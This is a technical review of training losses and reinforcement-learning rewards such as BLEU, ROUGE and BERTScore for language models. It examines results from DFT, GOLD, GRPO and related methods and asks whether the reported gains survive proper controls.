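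The comparison has no continued cross-entropy run. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues trained the baseline until it stopped improving on validation data, then trained only the BERTScore models further. The baseline's convergence makes it less likely that more cross-entropy epochs would have helped, but O'Neill and colleagues' experiments show that it doesn't rule this out. A few more epochs would have tested this with little compute. The sparsemax models also trained further and got worse, so extra training at least didn't guarantee a higher score.

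On the German–English validation set, the gain in BERTScore was brief, peaking early in the second epoch and disappearing by the fourth. BLEU dropped while BERTScore rose. In the paper's test-set table, two of the three German–English models score slightly below the baseline in BLEU, although Jauregi Unanue and colleagues write that the trade-off disappeared on the test set and that every fine-tuned model beat the baseline in BLEU.

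### Changing the loss without adding steps

An experiment can also avoid the problem of longer training by switching the loss partway through a run of fixed length. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, took this approach. A scoring rule grades predicted probabilities once the outcome is known, and it is strictly proper if only the true probabilities earn the best expected grade. Cross-entropy comes from one such rule. Another is the Brier score, which gives the loss

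$$L_{\text{Brier}} = -2p_y + \sum_v p_v^2$$

for a correct token $y$, up to a constant. A third, the spherical score, divides $p_y$ by the length of the vector of probabilities. None of these measures text quality as BLEU does. All three losses have the same optimum, so any difference between them must come from the path of training or from the model's failure to reach the optimum.

The Brier loss takes a very different path. Its push on the correct token's logit is

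$$2p_y\Big(1 - 2p_y + \sum_v p_v^2\Big)$$

where cross-entropy has $1-p_y$. If the correct token has a probability of 0.01 and a rival has 0.90, cross-entropy pushes with a strength of 0.99 and the Brier loss with 0.04. For 350 at 0.40 against 530 at 0.45, the strengths are much closer, 0.60 and about 0.45. The Brier loss thus largely ignores tokens that the model finds very unlikely, which would explain why it did worst when Shao and colleagues trained models with it from scratch. A new model finds nearly every token unlikely.

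The Brier and spherical losses did better as a final stage of training. For English–German translation, each replaced cross-entropy for the last 50,000 of 200,000 steps. The control is a run that uses cross-entropy for all 200,000 steps, provided the learning rate follows the same schedule in both. BLEU was 27.61 with cross-entropy throughout, 28.01 with a switch to the Brier loss and 28.07 with a switch to the spherical loss. For English–French, the scores were 41.92, 42.50 and 42.09, respectively. In a separate test, Shao and colleagues continued training a finished English–German model. With cross-entropy, all its scores fluctuated around their old values. With either new loss, BLEU rose but the log-probability of the references got clearly worse.

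These gains depend on what else the baseline includes. Label smoothing is a common technique that replaces the target of 1 for the correct token with, say, 0.9, and spreads the rest over the vocabulary. On a smaller dataset of translations from ten languages into English, average BLEU was as follows:

| Final stage | Without label smoothing | With label smoothing in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
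| Cross-entropy throughout | 32.81 | 33.91 |
| Brier loss | 33.44 | 33.63 |
| Spherical loss | 33.75 | 33.86 |

Label smoothing alone raised the score more than either new loss did, and once the baseline used label smoothing, switching to the new losses lowered the score slightly. Shao and colleagues recovered a gain of about half a point by designing a smoothed version of each loss. Similarly, a score-weighted loss could easily beat a plain baseline but not a well-tuned one.

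They also found larger gains when fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions. Replacing cross-entropy with the Brier loss throughout fine-tuning raised its average BLEU over four translation tasks by 3.3 points, and that of the 13-billion-parameter model by 1.6. They used the same training data for both losses, so longer training doesn't explain these gains either.

### Earlier ways of weighting the reference

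The losses that most resemble the score-weighted one keep cross-entropy and multiply it by a weight that comes from the model's own probabilities. An early example is GOLD, which Pang and He (2020) proposed in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*. In its best-performing version, reference token $t$ gets the weight

$$w_t = \max\big(u,\ \tilde{p}(y_t)\big)\ \sum_{j=t}^{t+5} p_0(y_j)$$

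Here $\tilde{p}$ comes from a copy of the model that is updated every few thousand steps, $p_0$ comes from the model before this stage, and $u$ is a floor between 0 and 0.2. A token counts for more if the model already assigns high probability to it and to the five tokens after it. The weight is therefore larger for references, and parts of references, that resemble what the model would write.

On the task of writing questions about a passage, GOLD raised a recurrent network's BLEU from 14.23 to 16.10 and the pretrained model BART's from 20.68 to 21.98. On news summaries, it raised BART's ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) from 21.28 to 22.09. Raters compared outputs on 200 examples for each of three tasks and preferred GOLD's more often on all three. The margins are fairly convincing on the two summary datasets (75 wins to 49 losses and 70 to 43), but the margin on questions (76 to 57) could be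 chance.

GOLD starts from a model that has finished ordinary training, and Pang and He report no run that continued that training with the plain loss. Under GOLD, the recurrent network's BLEU improved while its perplexity on unseen questions rose from 29 to 158. The missing run matters because Carlsson and colleagues later got the same combination, better text and much worse perplexity, from many extra epochs of plain cross-entropy.

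A simpler version of GOLD partly substitutes for the missing control, because it also has the extra training stage but drops the sum and uses only the floored probability as the weight. It reached a BLEU of 14.96 on the question task, 1.1 points below the full version, so at least that much of the full version's gain seems to come from the choice of weight. On summaries with a recurrent network, ROUGE-2 was 17.10 before GOLD, 17.16 with the simple weight and 17.81 with the full weight.

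The decoding method matters here as well, as Pang and He's validation scores for the question task show:

| Decoding | Plain training | GOLD | Difference in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 14.13 | 16.06 | +1.93 |
| Beam of 5 | 14.07 | 15.74 | +1.67 |
| Sampling from the 5 likeliest tokens | 11.27 | 15.41 | +4.14 |
| Sampling from the 20 likeliest tokens | 10.08 | 15.38 | +5.30 |

Unlike the WMT'14 gain, this one remains under beam search, though random sampling makes it look almost three times as large. A model with concentrated probabilities rarely samples a bad token, so sampling hurts it much less than it hurts a plainly trained model.

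That concentration is a drawback when an input has many good outputs. Pang and He found that their summaries used about as many distinct words as those from plain training, but *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) tested GOLD on other data and found that it had the highest repetition rate and the lowest diversity of the methods in one comparison.

Loss truncation gives each example a weight of 1 or 0. Kang and Hashimoto (2020) used it in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* to stop models from inventing facts. They read 300 news headlines from a training set and found that 35% contained something the article didn't support, such as a day of the week. The average loss on those headlines was 34.3, compared with 20.5 on the rest. So they trained on everything, then skipped every example whose loss was in the top 60% of recent examples.

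This study did match the total number of training steps, including the first stage. With unrestricted sampling from both models, a combined measure of quality and diversity rose from 0.55 to 0.58, with quality rising from 0.58 to 0.70 and diversity falling from 0.98 to 0.88. Raters also gave the truncated model's headlines 3.79 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.51 for the plain model with beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines. But for the truncated model's headlines in that test, Kang and Hashimoto generated many candidates and selected from those the model rated most probable. They didn't apply the same selection to the plain model, so the accuracy gain may come as much from decoding as from training.

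The result is still a warning about weighting by $1-s$, which would probably concentrate training on exactly the headlines that Kang and Hashimoto removed.

Reward-augmented maximum likelihood, from Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, changes the reference instead of its weight. It trains the model with the ordinary loss on altered copies of the reference, and draws each copy $\hat{y}$ with a probability proportional to

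$$e^{\,r(\hat{y},\,y)/\tau}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\tau$ sets how far the copies may stray. Norouzi and colleagues used the negative edit distance, which is minus the number of changes that turn one text into the other, and reported notable improvements over a maximum-likelihood baseline in speech recognition and translation. The method can teach alternatives to the reference, which a score-weighted loss cannot, but only as well as the reward can judge them. In the recipe line, changing 350 to 530 costs one edit, and so does changing "bake" to "cook". The model would see the dangerous copy as often as the harmless one.

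### Reweighted fine-tuning since 2025

Interest in such weights revived when Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, introduced dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which weights each reference token by its current probability. DFT is nearly the simple version of GOLD, but without the floor and the delayed copy. Wu and colleagues derived it by rewriting the cross-entropy gradient as a policy gradient, in which the model gets a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference, divided by the probability it gave the reference. Dividing by the probability makes the gradient very large when the reference is unlikely, and DFT's weight cancels this division.

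Five models were each fine-tuned twice from the same starting point on the same 100,000 worked mathematics problems, once with plain cross-entropy and once with DFT. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 15.9% before fine-tuning, 18.0% after plain fine-tuning and 31.6% after DFT. For the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, the corresponding figures were 1.0%, 6.3% and 11.0%. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT passed the plain run's best final accuracy within 10 to 20 steps, so training longer with plain cross-entropy, within the length of that run, did not close the gap.

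An independent team got similar results in mathematics but not in programming. Li and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for one epoch with plain cross-entropy, DFT, two related losses that also favor likely tokens (ProFit and TALR), and EAFT, which gives more weight to tokens where the model's prediction is uncertain. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Loss | Math, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Math, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math, Qwen3-4B | Code, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Code, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Code, Qwen3-4B |
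|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 10.15 | 10.03 | 22.01 | 26.38 | 38.50 | 39.70 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 15.47 | 21.93 | 20.00 | 30.19 | 43.22 | 45.72 |
| DFT | 32.81 | 37.52 | 34.66 | 32.81 | 42.22 | 40.04 |
| ProFit | 26.92 | 34.44 | 32.67 | 33.29 | 42.15 | 44.23 |
| TALR | 28.15 | 35.77 | 33.89 | 34.71 | 43.63 | 40.72 |
| EAFT | 14.40 | 22.73 | 19.75 | 31.12 | 41.54 | 42.13 |

In mathematics, EAFT is almost a control with an uninformative weight. Like the other three losses, it weights tokens unevenly, but it does no better than plain cross-entropy, so their large gains must depend on favoring likely tokens. In programming, DFT barely improved Qwen3-4B, while plain cross-entropy raised its score by six points.

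Wu and colleagues found a similar failure on questions about facts. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT hardly trains on facts the model hasn't learned, because the model gives them a low probability. The Qwen models had probably already learned much of the mathematics, and plain fine-tuning on someone else's solutions may have disrupted what they had learned. Qwen3-4B was worse at mathematics after plain fine-tuning than before it. Plain fine-tuning may need a lower learning rate or different data to be a useful baseline there.

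Part of the gain in mathematics may also come from decoding. Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem at a temperature of 1.0, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A long solution then involves hundreds of random draws, and one bad token can ruin it. DFT makes the model's probabilities much more concentrated. In Pang and He's experiment, sampling exaggerated the benefit of a similar weight. A comparison under greedy decoding would show how much of the 13.6-point difference between DFT and plain fine-tuning remains.

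Wu and colleagues' most relevant test for BLEU weighting gave every token in an example the same weight. When that weight was the probability of the whole solution, accuracy was 15.8%, no better than before training, presumably because such probabilities are so small that the loss almost vanishes. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities avoids that problem, but accuracy reached only 17.2%, slightly below plain cross-entropy. Almost all of DFT's advantage therefore came from weighting tokens within an example differently, which a sentence-level BLEU score cannot do. The test doesn't rule out a benefit from BLEU, which might carry information that the model's probabilities lack.

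### Weights from a frozen model

DFT's weights change as the model learns, and they reinforce its preferences. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, worked out where this leads. If each round of training reaches its optimum before the weights update, then after $k$ rounds

$$p_k(v) \propto p_0(v)\; p_{\text{data}}(v)^{k}$$

Suppose a piece of text is followed by one token 60% of the time in the data and by another 40% of the time, and the model starts by giving them equal probability. The first token has a probability of 0.60 after one round, 0.88 after five and 0.98 after ten. In the limit, the model always writes the first token. Weights from a frozen model tilt the probabilities only once, however long training lasts.

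Real training stops well before that limit, but *PriFT* shows the start of the process. It sorted the reference tokens of 64 unseen medical examples into five groups by their initial probability and tracked them through DFT. The tokens that began as likely soon had probabilities near 1, while the least likely fell towards 0. Several weighting rules worked better when *PriFT* took the token weights from the original model's predictions instead of the current model's. For instance, this change added 1.9 to 3.3 points of accuracy on medical questions when tokens were selected by probability or by uncertainty.

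The same experiment gives mixed evidence for learning mainly from likely tokens. Plain fine-tuning reached 33.4%, and weighting tokens by the original model's probabilities reached 35.8%. Training only on the less likely half of the tokens did almost as well, at 35.7%, while training only on the likelier half reached 30.6%, below the untrained model's 31.4%. The model can probably learn little from the likelier half because it already predicts many of those tokens with near certainty. Weighting by probability still lets it learn from tokens of intermediate probability.

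Two other methods try to measure how useful a token is instead of how likely. *VCORE* (2025) describes taking a small trial step on a separate batch and giving more weight to the tokens whose loss responds most. Hu and colleagues give a frozen copy of the model the correct answer to a problem, then weight each token of the worked solution by the probability this copy assigns to it. By Bayes' rule, this weight equals the token's ordinary probability times the factor by which the token makes the correct answer more likely. They report better results than plain fine-tuning and the other weighted losses in their main mathematics and programming tests.

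In the *PriFT* experiments, though, loss weights from a frozen copy of the model worked noticeably worse when the copy had already trained on 2,000 examples than when it was the original model. Weights from copies with more training eventually did worse than continually updated weights. For a BLEU-weighted loss, this suggests scoring the starting model's outputs once and keeping those weights throughout training.

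## Rewarding the model's own outputs with BLEU or ROUGE

Unlike the losses described so far, which train the model on reference text, policy gradient methods train it on text it has just written. The score still multiplies the log-probability of the training text. A high score can therefore reinforce a good paraphrase, and with one small change, a low score can push the model away from a bad output.

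Researchers have used BLEU and ROUGE as rewards since about 2015. A few ran controls that the recipe-model experiment lacked, such as a constant or random reward.

### One sampled output at a time

The simplest policy gradient method, REINFORCE, tries to raise the model's average reward over everything it might write for an input $x$:

$$R = \sum_y p(y|x)\,r(y)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the BLEU or ROUGE score of output $y$. Nobody can add up all possible outputs. But $\nabla p$ equals $p\,\nabla \log p$, so the gradient is also an average over the model's outputs:

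$$\nabla R = \sum_y p(y|x)\,r(y)\,\nabla \log p(y|x)$$

The software can estimate such an average by sampling. It draws an output, scores it against the reference, and takes a step that raises the output's log-probability in proportion to the score. The code for the score-weighted loss needs only small changes to do this. It has to sample the outputs at random, compute the cross-entropy on them instead of on the references, and sum the token losses instead of averaging them.

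In the recipe line, the model gives 350, the correct token, a probability of 0.40 and 530 a probability of 0.45. When it samples 530, the line still gets a BLEU of 0.49, so the step raises the logit of 530 by 0.27 and lowers that of 350 by 0.20. When it samples 350, the reward is 1, and the logit of 350 rises by 0.60. If every other wrong token also gets a reward of 0.49, the average step raises the logit of 350 by 0.12 and lowers that of 530 by 0.09. The average step is therefore in the right direction, but more than half of the individual steps lower the logit of the correct token.

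A reward baseline reduces this noise. The software subtracts a number $b$ from each reward before multiplying. The probabilities always add up to 1, so

$$\sum_y p(y|x)\,b\,\nabla \log p(y|x) = b\,\nabla \sum_y p(y|x) = 0$$

and the average step stays the same. With $b$ equal to the average reward, here 0.69, the sample with 530 degrees gets a weight of −0.20. The step now lowers the logit of 530 by 0.11 and raises that of 350 by 0.08, so even the bad sample teaches the model something useful. Developers use a running average of past rewards as the baseline, or a small network's prediction, or the score of the model's greedy output.

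### Comparing several outputs for one input

Minimum risk training samples several outputs for the same input and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$Q(y_i) = \frac{p(y_i|x)^\alpha}{\sum_j p(y_j|x)^\alpha}$$

It then raises the average reward under $Q$, written $\bar r$. The constant $\alpha$ controls how evenly the outputs count. Working out the gradient gives

$$\nabla \bar r = \alpha \sum_i Q(y_i)\,\big(r(y_i) - \bar r\big)\,\nabla \log p(y_i|x)$$

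so the method has a baseline built in, and each output competes with the others in its sample. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, proved that this procedure doesn't maximize the true expected reward. In their example, a model with one parameter settles at 0.295 when the best value is 0.25. The error costs only 0.002 in expected reward there, although they note that other examples can put the two values much further apart.

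Most recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It also samples a group of outputs for each input, and it turns their rewards into advantages, given here as in Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \varepsilon}$$

Four outputs with BLEU scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 get advantages of −1.17, −0.65, 0.39 and 1.43. Training lowers the probability of the first two and raises that of the others, even though all four are poor matches for the reference. For each output, the software maximizes

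$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_i\big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the output's current probability divided by its probability under an earlier copy of the model. The clipping removes the incentive to move an output's probability more than about 20% in the favored direction. Most versions also add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the reward differences doesn't matter. With two outputs per group, the advantages are about +1 and −1 whether the BLEU scores differ by 0.3 or by 0.03. If all outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and only the drift penalty remains, as *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A constant reward is therefore useless as a control under GRPO, so researchers use random rewards instead.

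### What carries over to a weighted loss

If a BLEU reward improves a model, then BLEU contains information worth training on, but multiplying cross-entropy by BLEU may not make use of it. The improvement could come from pushing the model away from its bad outputs or from practice at continuing its own text, and the score-weighted loss provides neither.

The failures of rewarding sampled outputs don't carry over well to scaling the training loss either. A policy gradient can reinforce only what the model samples, so a correct token with a probability of 0.001 will rarely be reinforced. Any cross-entropy loss on the reference raises that token's probability directly.

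The controls apply more readily to reward training, because a reward stage usually follows ordinary training, as the score-weighted stage did in LLaVA-Chef. In both cases, the gain could come from the score or from the extra training.

### Whether the reward matters

The gains in translation are often small to begin with. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, applied REINFORCE with a BLEU reward to strong translation models and averaged at least five runs:

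| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Followed by REINFORCE | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| Followed by 70% REINFORCE, 30% cross-entropy | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

In two of the three tasks, mixing some cross-entropy back in added about as much improvement as the reward had. The study has no run that continued with cross-entropy alone, so part of the improvement in the last row may come from further ordinary training. A learned baseline made no difference.

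In *RewardsOfSum*, Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021) rewarded summaries for ROUGE-L and beat the starting model on most of nine datasets. But cross-entropy made up 70–90% of their loss, and no run continued with cross-entropy alone, so here too the gains could have come from longer training. The large share of cross-entropy was necessary, since in a validation test on news articles with plain REINFORCE, ROUGE-1 was 35.6 with 90% cross-entropy and 3.5 with 10%.

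Choshen and colleagues tested whether the reward mattered. They trained a German–English model with cross-entropy until its validation BLEU stopped rising, then continued with REINFORCE and a BLEU reward. BLEU on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the second stage with a reward of 1 for every output, it rose to 30.72.

The average gradient from a constant reward is zero, for the same reason that a baseline is harmless, so the reward shouldn't teach the model anything. But individual steps still change the model. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.9. Nine times out of ten, the model samples that token and the step raises its logit by 0.1. Otherwise, the model samples another token and the step lowers the likely token's logit by 0.9. These changes cancel out in the long run, but each context comes up only a few times in training, so in most contexts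 the most likely token becomes even more likely.

Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect and suspect that it accounts for much of the gain in BLEU. With the BLEU reward, their translation model spread probability less evenly over the possible next tokens, and its entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Subtracting a baseline that brought the average reward to zero stopped the model from learning at all, although a baseline ought to help.

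Sharper probabilities can't be the whole mechanism. If training left the order of the tokens unchanged, greedy decoding would produce the same text, although beam search might not. Choshen and colleagues found that the reference token ranked first more often after training, and the pattern was similar with the constant reward. They don't explain how a reward without information could cause this.

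Their simulations suggest why the real reward added so little. The correct token earned a reward of 2, other likely tokens earned 1 and the rest earned 0. REINFORCE made the correct token the most likely within 100,000 steps only if it started second. In the recipe line, 350 starts second, so REINFORCE can fix that kind of mistake. But when the real model didn't rank the reference token first, that token was fourth or lower about half the time.

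Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed these conclusions. They used German–English again, in two settings. In one, the reward stage used the same kind of text as the first stage, and in the other it used text from a new domain. These are BLEU scores with a beam of five, averaged over three runs for every row but the first:

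| Training | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reward stage | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| The same, with slightly less random sampling | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the references | | 29.38 |

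The reward clearly matters in the new domain. A constant reward produced no gain, and each improvement in how the method used BLEU increased the gain. The baseline also helped, which directly contradicts what Choshen and colleagues found.

The constant-reward runs have the same new-domain scores as the starting model, to the second decimal, at every beam size and with no variation between runs, even though their token probabilities changed enormously. Presumably no later checkpoint beat the starting one on validation data, so the table repeats the starting score. The result still counts against peakiness as an explanation, since these runs became more peaked than any others and gained nothing.

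The same-domain run is a weaker test because the constant reward hardly produced the effect that was supposed to raise BLEU. The most likely tokens rose in probability by only 1%, compared with 25% with the BLEU reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer had cut the learning rate to a tenth because constant rewards were harmful at the normal rate.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer think the two studies differ because a model has little left to learn from text like its training data. That seems right, and it means that a developer who adds a stage on the same training set, as Mohbat and Zaki did, can expect a smaller gain. The largest same-domain gain in the table is 0.56 points with beam search and 1.03 with greedy decoding, so beam search again removes about half of the gain.

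The last row of the table is the most important for a developer who has references, because it shows that plain fine-tuning beat the best reward method by 2.3 points. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used BLEU to imitate human ratings for cases without references, where a reward is one of the few ways to learn, so they weren't trying to beat fine-tuning. Their same-domain experiments didn't include a run that continued training with cross-entropy. Zhukov and colleagues included that control, and beam search halved the advantage of REINFORCE in their experiments too.

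### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU as a reward on general instructions, such as requests for an essay or advice, where good answers can differ much more than good translations of the same sentence.

They first checked whether BLEU matches human preferences. They took about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and used only pairs in which the user had preferred one. They had strong language models write reference answers, then counted how often the preferred answer had the higher BLEU. With five references, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer agreed 65.1% of the time, and two reward models, networks trained on human preferences, agreed 76.7% and 77.6% of the time.

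Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the reference. It was above 72% with a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 60.9% with one from a model of half a billion parameters, which was worse than choosing by length. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where two correct solutions may share few words.

For training, Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts with references, mostly writing tasks. They had each model answer them before training and kept the 5,000 prompts on which its answers had the lowest BLEU. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts, the choice of examples mattered more than almost anything else:

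| Prompts used to train Qwen2.5-7B | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No training | 34.3 |
| Highest initial BLEU | 33.4 |
| Middling initial BLEU | 38.8 |
| Random | 40.7 |
| Lowest initial BLEU | 45.3 |

This supports concentrating on low-scoring examples, as a weight of $1-s$ would. But a low score here often meant that the untrained model had ignored the instruction. In one example, it answered a request for headlines with a programming exercise partly in Korean. Once a model follows instructions, a low score is more likely to come from different wording or a bad reference. The table's results also come from training with GRPO, which can reinforce any answer that scores better than others in its group. Chang and colleagues report no such comparison for fine-tuning on the references.

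In the main experiment, GRPO sampled eight answers of at most 512 tokens for each prompt and used each answer's BLEU score against the reference as its reward. One pass through the 5,000 prompts took 1,250 steps. Chang and colleagues trained two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B this way. They first fine-tuned the Llama model on all 50,000 prompts so that it could hold a conversation. A language model graded the answers on four benchmarks.

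They also ran GRPO with random rewards between 0 and 1, because other researchers had found that random rewards improved some Qwen models at mathematics. In this experiment, random rewards raised the larger Qwen model's average only from 34.3 to 35.3 and lowered the smaller one's from 30.1 to 25.8. BLEU rewards raised the averages to 44.6 and 33.8. So most of the improvement here came from the score itself, unlike in Choshen and colleagues' result.

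### Fine-tuning for the same number of steps

The random reward rules out the extra GRPO steps as an explanation, but it leaves open whether ordinary training on the same references would have done as well. The main results compare GRPO with one epoch of fine-tuning, which takes only about 157 steps. In an appendix, Chang and colleagues extended the fine-tuning to 1,250 steps:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
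|---|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on references, 1 epoch | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning on references, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU, 1,250 steps | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model, 1,250 steps | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU reward minus 1-epoch fine-tuning | +4.6 | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| BLEU reward minus 1,250-step fine-tuning | −1.2 | −3.9 | +0.1 |

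GRPO with the BLEU reward does worse on both Qwen models than fine-tuning with the plain loss for the same number of steps. It looks clearly better than one epoch of fine-tuning, but training for longer with the plain loss added 5.8 and 5.5 points, more than switching to GRPO did.

Llama's average instead fell by 1.1 points with longer fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence because the whole drop comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark of just 80 questions. The other three scores barely changed. Llama had also trained on these 5,000 examples before, as part of the larger set, so it had less to gain from repeating them.

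Chang and colleagues caution that no strictly fair comparison is possible, because fine-tuning and GRPO optimize in fundamentally different ways. Still, the runs are more closely matched than this suggests, since each trains on about 40,000 texts. A fine-tuning batch holds 32 references, and a GRPO batch holds eight answers to each of four prompts. (The fine-tuning total works out to eight epochs, although the appendix says nine.) GRPO takes extra time to generate its texts, and it uses the references only through BLEU scores, while fine-tuning trains on them directly. The main fine-tuning runs also used a learning rate five times as high. Without repeated runs, the gap of 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model could be chance. The gap of 3.9 on the smaller one probably isn't, since fine-tuning won on all four benchmarks.

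The remaining results in favor of BLEU lack this control. On three sets of factual questions, the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.5, 89.0 and 54.2 on a measure of how many claims a web search supports, while the fine-tuned model scored 45.0, 81.6 and 51.4. But the fine-tuned model appears to be the one from the main experiment, which was trained for a single epoch. The first gap is also partly due to length, because the measure rewards giving enough correct claims and the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter.

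The human evaluation compared training on the BLEU reward with training on the reward model, and did not include fine-tuning. Two annotators, both co-authors who had not seen any outputs before, read 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each answer. They judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. The second annotator preferred the other model's answer in the remaining 47.5%, so if that annotator called more than 5% of the pairs a tie, the BLEU-trained model lost more often than it won. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other. Still, the evaluation makes it unlikely that BLEU training ruined the text, which is a reasonable fear with such a crude reward.

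### When trimming the output closes the gap

A reward may also teach the model something that a line of code could do. Solway (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning*, compared fine-tuning with PPO, an older method related to GRPO that trains a second network to predict future rewards. Solway trained a model to tell real summaries from spoiled ones, such as those with shuffled words or endless repetition, and used it for the reward instead of BLEU or ROUGE. The reward also included a penalty for every token beyond the length of the reference.

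Both methods trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch, on summaries of short chats and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Solway then cut the fine-tuned model's outputs off at the first line break and scored them again:

| Measure | Fine-tuned | PPO | Fine-tuned, cut at the first line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra words, chats | 12.7 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| ROUGE-L F1, chats | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
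| BLEURT, chats | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Extra words, news | 42.0 | −1.1 | −1.8 |
| ROUGE-L F1, news | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| BLEURT, news | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

On the news articles, PPO raised ROUGE-L by more than half, and the cut raised it slightly further. The fine-tuned model evidently wrote a good summary and then kept writing. Solway notes that cutting works only for certain kinds of data, and that a reward could target faults that are harder to remove afterwards, such as invented facts.

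Fine-tuning for longer might also have solved the problem. In experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, repeating the examples made models far more likely to finish their answers. A developer who sees a large gain from a score-weighted loss can easily check for this problem by trimming the control's outputs to a sensible length and scoring them again.

### Newer studies with a fine-tuning control

GRPO can work poorly when it starts from a fine-tuned model. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that fine-tuned translation models have low entropy, and that gradients vanish when standard GRPO starts from them. If a model is nearly certain of every token, its sampled translations are almost identical, and their rewards differ too little for GRPO to learn from. Chang and colleagues also found that their Qwen models did worse with fine-tuning before GRPO than with GRPO alone.

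Garcia-Estrada and colleagues applied GRPO without fine-tuning the model first. They trained a translation model with 600 million parameters on about 1,000 English sentences, using two learned scores that compare a translation with its source and need no reference. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on human translations of those sentences for one or three epochs. GRPO ran for three epochs. The table shows the gains over the starting model in chrF++, which counts matching runs of characters and words:

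| Target language | Fine-tuning, 1 epoch | Fine-tuning, 3 epochs | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | +1.10 | +2.48 | +2.93 |
| Tibetan | +1.43 | +2.85 | +3.01 |
| Swahili | +1.18 | +2.70 | +1.88 |
| Turkish | +0.68 | +1.80 | +0.95 |
| Traditional Chinese | +3.74 | +5.67 | +5.07 |
| Arabic | +0.41 | +1.27 | +0.10 |

GRPO beats one epoch of fine-tuning in all of these languages except Arabic, but it beats three epochs only in Basque and Tibetan. The Tibetan result also depends on the metric, because COMET-22, a learned score that does use the reference, rose by 0.068 with three epochs of fine-tuning and by 0.004 with GRPO. Still, GRPO trained without any translated sentences, which makes it attractive for languages with few translations, although a developer with enough references to compute BLEU doesn't lack translations.

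*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) compares ROUGE-L, BERTScore and two learned rewards by using each to train small Qwen models with GRPO. A language model rated the answers from models trained on learned rewards well above those from models trained on word overlap or fine-tuned on the references. By contrast, Chang and colleagues selected hard prompts and found BLEU nearly as good as a reward model on Qwen2.5-7B.

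The choice of reward also affects which metric improves. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compares BLEU, three kinds of ROUGE, and METEOR as rewards for training a model that answers questions about recordings. Each reward gave the best result on its own metric, usually with somewhat worse results on the others, and the BLEU reward gave the best average score. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Rewarding BLEURT similarity to the reference gave a BLEURT of 0.726 and a ROUGE-L of 0.167, while rewarding agreement among the model's own outputs gave 0.637 and 0.243.

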